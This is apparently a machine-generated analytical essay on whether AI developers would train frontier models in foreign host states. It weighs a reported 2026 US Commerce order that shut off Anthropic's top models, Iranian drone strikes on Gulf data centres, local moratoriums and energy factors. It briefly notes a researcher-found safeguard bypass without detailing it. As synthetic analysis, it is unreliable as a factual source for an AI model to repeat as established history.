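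On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

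The dispute began after an Amazon researcher reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help attackers hack computer systems (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models four days later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Woodward and Rogoyski say international access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

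Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in that half-year. Assuming the two models earned a fifth of it and no customers switched to the company's other models, 18 days without them would have cost about $320 million. This suggests that one dispute at home can cost more than the $200 million a year that a developer might save by moving.

Anthropic had also been in dispute with the government that February, when it refused Pentagon demands concerning autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that restrictions like those of June could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A commentator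 quoted by Fortune (2026) expected another standoff within weeks. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic listed selective enforcement and visa decisions affecting its staff among its risks. Control over visas would give the US government some of the leverage that a host state has over foreign technicians.

These events are a serious objection to the premise that the risk is greater abroad. The American government disrupted a frontier developer's business, while there is no public case of a host state carrying out any of the four acts against a frontier training site.

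Moving abroad would not have protected Anthropic from Lutnick's letter, which required a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. If Anthropic had kept the models at a site in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed permission to send new copies there or to let Emirati technicians work with the models. An American developer that moves abroad is therefore subject to the host government as well as its own. A developer from a country with less control over chips and cloud services might gain more independence from its own government by leaving.

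The legal basis for the order remains uncertain. The Commerce Department had not previously treated a model, or access to one, as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government kept the broader export powers behind the diffusion rule when it withdrew the rule. It can therefore use a single letter to block the export of a particular model, even without a general ban.

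The order also gave host states a stronger reason to steal weights, because it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users within days. The French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained copies of open-weight models and the machines to run them. A host with a frontier model on its territory could copy it without permission to protect itself against a cutoff.

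The June order also differed from the seizure and theft that developers fear abroad, because it restricted access but took no chips or weights. Anthropic recovered its sales once the government relented, but a developer whose weights are stolen cannot make them secret again.

### Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf

If a developer could find a host state with few rules and little risk, neither would deter it from training models there. Three kinds of host come closest to this, each in a different way.

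| Host | Local rules a training site would meet | Main protection against the host |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Provincial limits on grid connections | Independent courts |
| Nordic countries | Building and environmental permits, and EU energy reporting in Denmark, Finland and Sweden | Independent courts and legal limits on surveillance |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Few siting rules | The host's need for more American chips |

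Canada is the strongest counterexample. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Canada shares intelligence closely with the United States, and its intelligence service needs a judge's warrant for intrusive searches. The diffusion rule put Canada in its most trusted group, along with Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

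Canada still has powers that a developer might fear. Its Emergencies Act lets the federal government requisition property in some emergencies, with compensation. If the compensation was too low, an American developer would have to rely on Canadian courts, because the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA does not let American investors bring investment treaty claims against Canada.

Electricity is the larger obstacle. In June 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited the first round of large new connections to a total of 1,200 megawatts, enough for six 200-megawatt sites. A developer that left the United States to avoid waiting for a grid connection could therefore face a wait in Canada too.

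The Nordic countries are also relatively trustworthy. Training there brings no additional duties under the EU's AI Act. But the EU requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use every year, so a developer that left the United States to avoid power monitoring would face a form of it in Finland. Local permits can also cause delays, as they did for Google's Finnish project.

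Nordic intelligence services have access powers too. Sweden's signals intelligence agency can tap cross-border cables with a special court's permission, but it would need different powers to enter a building. Finland has a more obvious third-state problem because it shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

The Gulf states offer cheap energy and permissive siting rules, but a developer there has the least protection against the host state and remains subject to American regulation. Woodward and Rogoyski say the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get access to American technology. A developer in Abu Dhabi may therefore avoid an American county's building rules but still need Washington's approval for every shipment of chips.

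Light regulation and trustworthiness are both matters of degree, so the premise that no host offers both is too strong as stated. Moving abroad makes sense if a developer can find one host where it would save more than it expects to lose. If moving to Canada added a 0.1% annual risk of a $56 billion loss, the expected loss would be $56 million a year. An annual saving of $200 million would easily justify the move, but if Canadian grid limits reduced the saving to $50 million, the developer would do slightly better to stay at home.

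## Where developers have built and trained

Developers rarely explain why they rejected a site, so the best test of the argument is where they have built and what they do there. Chinese companies are the clearest reported case of developers training their best models abroad.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They rented the chips and used them over the internet. In similar deals, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia chips, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 in Indonesia, enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to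 train one.

American export controls drove these Chinese companies abroad. Washington restricted sales of the best chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere, so they could use them by training in another country. They gained much more from moving than an American developer would from an earlier grid connection, because their alternative was to train on weaker or scarcer chips.

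The companies also had less to lose than the owners of the sites. If Malaysia or Indonesia had seized a cluster, the owner would have lost the chips, while the Chinese tenant would have lost time and any prepaid rent. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, so nobody needs to steal those after release. A developer that gains a lot from training abroad and risks little can accept a fairly high chance of interference by the host.

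Fear of spying probably affected which host countries Chinese companies chose. They could also lawfully rent chips inside the United States, but Tan thinks they most likely preferred other countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within its own borders. American law lets the government obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. These providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, but they have the technical means to do so.

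The export rules of the time make this explanation more plausible. The Commerce Department could attach conditions to chips sent to foreign data centres, but it had few ways to stop a Chinese company from renting chips already in the United States. A developer that feared only a cutoff would therefore have had some reason to choose an American site.

The explanation is still an inference, and little public information exists about how much computing power Chinese companies rent in the United States. Southeast Asia is also closer to China, and a Chinese company training models in Virginia would attract attention from Congress. Training in Malaysia offers less protection from American intelligence if an American company operates the data centre, because American law still applies to the operator.

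If Tan is right, fear of spying influenced where these companies trained abroad but did not keep them at home. They avoided their own government's main rival, which threatens them much more than Canada would threaten an American developer. The main public threat to their rentals also comes from Washington, as the supplier of the chips, rather than from the host states. Many of the contracts run for five to seven years, but the American remote-access rule of November 2026 could end some early.

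### American developers' sites abroad

American developers can buy advanced chips at home, so they have less reason to train models abroad. None appears to have said publicly that it will train a frontier model at any of the foreign sites in the table.

| Site | Planned size | Stated use | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt | Inference | Energy, chips and access for users |
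| Google, four places in Finland | €13 billion | Gemini, Search, Maps and YouTube | Existing grid infrastructure |
| Meta, north of Edmonton, Alberta | 1 gigawatt | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, Point Tupper, Nova Scotia | 95 megawatts | None reported | Less dependence on the United States |

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, also described inference when he said, according to Reuters, that the completed Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

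OpenAI's other foreign projects suggest that host-state risk does not determine where it builds. By April 2026 the company had paused its Stargate projects in the United Kingdom and Norway, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. Both countries have independent courts and are close American allies, yet work in Abu Dhabi continued. If fear of the host had been the main consideration, OpenAI should have paused Abu Dhabi first. The Decoder does not say why OpenAI stopped, but the cost of power or access to financing could explain the pauses better.

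Google's new Finnish sites will run services such as Gemini and Search, according to Telecompaper's *Google invests EUR 13 bln in Finnish data centre and infrastructure*. Google also says the sites will support AI development in Finland and the rest of Europe, which is too vague to establish whether it will train Gemini there. The Business Times' *Google to invest 13 billion euros in AI infrastructure in Finland* reported that Google says it chose the locations for their existing grid infrastructure, which explains the choice of towns better than the choice of country. The newspaper adds that Finland has a cold climate and gets 96% of its electricity from carbon-free sources, and that public opposition has been milder than at some American sites. Google will also buy half the output of a Finnish nuclear plant. Trump blamed American permits for Google's decision.

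Meta announced its Alberta data centre in July 2026, and construction has begun, according to CityNews' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax* (2026). Alberta has abundant energy and offers developers a "concierge service" to guide them through approvals. The site is one gigawatt, as large as the planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, so Canada's limits on grid connections have not kept out every large project.

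Anthropic's site in Nova Scotia is much smaller. The company signed the lease, its first data centre agreement in Canada, in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*. CityNews' *Anthropic needs rapid growth to keep up spending* (2026) reported that the lease runs for 20 years and that EverWind, a Canadian company, will build and own the site, which should be complete around the end of 2027. EverWind says that it and its lenders bear the financial risk. If Canada seized the building, EverWind would lose the property, and Anthropic would lose the use of it and any chips it owned there.

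Anthropic may also build larger sites abroad. It is in talks to lease a 920-megawatt project northeast of Edmonton, according to a Globe and Mail report cited by CityNews. 陳 writes in *史上最大單體AI基建！Anthropic逃離美國 砸150億美元在澳洲建1.4GW算力堡壘* that the Australian Financial Review reported Anthropic wants at least 1.4 gigawatts in Australia for up to $15 billion. That is about $11 billion per gigawatt, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, so the figure probably leaves out most of the chips. 陳 attributes the plan mainly to obstacles to building in the United States but does not quote Anthropic saying so.

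The closest thing to evidence of frontier training abroad is a Financial Times report, relayed by the Greek site Newmoney in *Anthropic: Μέσα στην αυτοκρατορία data centers*, that Anthropic is developing about a dozen large data centres across North America to gain more control over the computing power it needs to train and run models. Anthropic will control the chips, and builders will follow its specifications. The Canadian sites could be part of this network, but the report does not say where the training will happen.

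The lack of announcements is weak evidence that frontier training happens only in developers' home countries. Developers have little reason to disclose which building will hold their next model, because doing so could help thieves.

### Foreign sites in Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares has to tell investors about risks that could seriously harm it. If Anthropic considered host states a major threat, its prospectus would be a natural place to say so.

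According to press accounts, the prospectus puts more emphasis on the risk of keeping sites at home. *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had signed letters of intent for new sites abroad. Sunnucks writes in *Data center diaspora* that the company wants foreign sites in order to "reduce concentration risks".

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises five main risks from more than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. One is that the company depends on chips made in Taiwan, where tensions with China could interrupt supplies. None of the five is a foreign government seizing a data centre or copying weights from one, although the full text may mention those risks. The prospectus also warns of theft by nation-states, but press accounts do not link that warning to sites abroad.

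Most of Anthropic's computing capacity is in the United States, so it has little abroad for a host state to seize. Its silence on seizure therefore would not prove that it trusts host states.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

A military attack provided the clearest test of how developers respond to danger abroad. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI says this was the first time anyone had used such weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

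Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the damage forced the data centres offline and disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. On 11 September, Reuters reported that the AWS website still listed service disruption in the region. By then the disruption had lasted more than six months, over twice as long as a 90-day training run, although some services may have returned much earlier.

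Iran's claim to have targeted the Bahrain site deliberately is hard to reconcile with RUSI's account, in which only debris hit the site. RUSI thinks Iran did deliberately target the two sites in the UAE. It suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and send a message to supporters of the American military. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings.

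The threat soon extended to AI sites. After the strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Oracle and Nvidia, both partners in Stargate UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Part of the danger to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi therefore comes from its own government's military presence.

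Emirati officials had planned to put all 5 gigawatts on one campus of 26 square kilometres, but they began revising that plan soon after the attacks started. Four sources told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

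Air defences reduce the danger but do not remove it. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that Iran had launched 5,208 drones during the war by 6 May, and that 253 of them, about 5%, had hit. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 at one data centre has a 64% chance of hitting it at least once. A drone can also disable a data centre without reaching the chips. According to Kahn, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that destroying some of the cooling machines can take a data centre fully offline.

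Dispersing the campus would limit the damage from one attack, but it would give the developer more buildings, cables and staff to protect from spies. It could also make training harder, because the chips in a training run need to be close together. Each site could still hold a frontier cluster if the campus were split into five sites of 1 gigawatt, but not if it were split into many small ones.

Investment continued after the strikes. The first phase of Stargate UAE went ahead, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would proceed. In May the Emirati ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Soliman argues that the Gulf's money, energy and location still make it attractive.

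American companies were more cautious. Soliman says most of the large American cloud companies had kept quiet about their plans and some were waiting to see how the war ended. Later in 2026, Meta, Google and Anthropic announced large projects in Canada, Finland and Malaysia. These announcements are consistent with a shift away from the Gulf, but the companies may have chosen those countries for other reasons.

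The strikes are also only indirect evidence about host-state risk, because Iran attacked both the UAE and the American companies there. OpenAI chose to stay despite the demonstrated danger, but its site was already under construction, and it would have recovered little by leaving because G42 was paying for the buildings. A developer choosing a new site does not have that reason to accept the danger.

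### Whether local moratoriums moved projects abroad

In the first three months of 2026, at least 75 American data centre projects worth more than $130 billion faced delay or cancellation because of opposition to them, according to the research firm Data Center Watch (Fortune, 2026). The firm counted 45 more, worth about $68 billion, from April to June. After residents objected and sued, the data centre company QTS abandoned a campus in Virginia that it had billed as the largest in the world.

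There appears to be no public case of a developer moving a blocked project to another country. Developers can usually look for another American site first. Baron Fung, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, told Reuters that they could do so if a project faced delay or cancellation. Financial Express notes that switching sites could add time and costs. Anthropic has several large agreements in Texas, including a $35 billion one for a data centre in Nueces County and a $9.1 billion one for a campus in Rockdale.

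Some states have also limited local governments' power to block data centres. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduces local control over zoning, according to another article in Fortune (2026). In Texas, Hood County rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene. But New Hampshire's legislature defeated a bill similar to West Virginia's. Developers have sued a township in Michigan and a county in North Carolina to overturn zoning decisions.

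Google and Meta are offering communities more money and promising to be more open about their plans, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. The payments make building at home more expensive, but it may still be cheaper than building abroad.

The best evidence that moratoriums push projects abroad is Anthropic's statement that it is expanding internationally to reduce its exposure to them. Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Malaysia is weaker evidence. Sunnucks reported that Google announced it the day after the November elections, but Google must have started planning an investment of that size before then.

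Stanislav Kazanov of the software company Innowise told Sunnucks that cloud companies would try friendlier US states, federal land and campuses with their own power before going abroad. He thought training was more likely to leave the country than services for American users. Under the host-state argument, training should be less likely to leave, because it exposes more of a developer's secrets. Arnold Platz, who runs an AI recycling company in Hungary, called the trend "diversification, not an exodus". These are industry opinions rather than counts of projects.

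It is also too early to see the full effect. Lior Prosor, an investor, said that data centres just starting the permit process would not start operating until the second half of 2028. A developer that lost a site to one of the November votes may not need a replacement before then.

Some foreign plans may partly be a way to bargain for permission to build in the United States. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, told CityNews that American companies negotiate better with utilities, states and communities at home if building elsewhere is a credible option.

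### Power, capital, chip licences and latency

Four other factors influence where developers build, and each can look like the effect of host-state risk or of regulation.

Electricity attracts developers to the Gulf, Finland and Alberta, whatever they think of the host government. The effect of regulation on where they build is hard to separate from that of power supply, because opponents of data centres often object to their demand for power. A company that leaves a county with a moratorium and little spare grid capacity may be leaving because of either.

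Capital matters most in the Gulf. Soliman says no other class of investor is prepared to spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a single gigawatt of computing power. Gulf states often finance the projects to attract American companies, which leaves those companies with less to lose. A developer may therefore build in Abu Dhabi without having concluded that the Emirati government is safe.

Chip licences affect where developers can build and what the host has to offer in return. The UAE gained access to Nvidia chips partly by agreeing to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to Reuters. Before that agreement in May 2025, a developer would have struggled to equip a frontier cluster there, so the lack of frontier training in the Gulf before then is poor evidence that developers feared the host.

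Latency, the delay between a request and a reply, is the hardest factor to separate from host-state risk. Soliman estimates that a round trip to users in South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the American east coast. The shorter delay gives developers a reason to run models in Abu Dhabi but no reason to train them there. Latency alone might therefore lead a developer to put inference in the Gulf and keep its training in Texas, which is the same division of work that host-state risk would be expected to produce.

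Canada is a better test of whether host-state risk deters developers from training abroad. American data centres can serve most Canadian users with little delay, so latency gives Anthropic or Meta hardly any reason to build in Canada. Daley says companies place computing power in the markets they serve, but a 920-megawatt site near Edmonton would probably provide far more than Anthropic's Canadian customers need. Access to electricity and opposition to data centres at home are more likely reasons. If Anthropic trains its best models in Alberta, host-state risk in a friendly country was not enough to stop it. If it uses comparable chips there only for inference, possible explanations include fear of the host state and the convenience of training near its own engineers.
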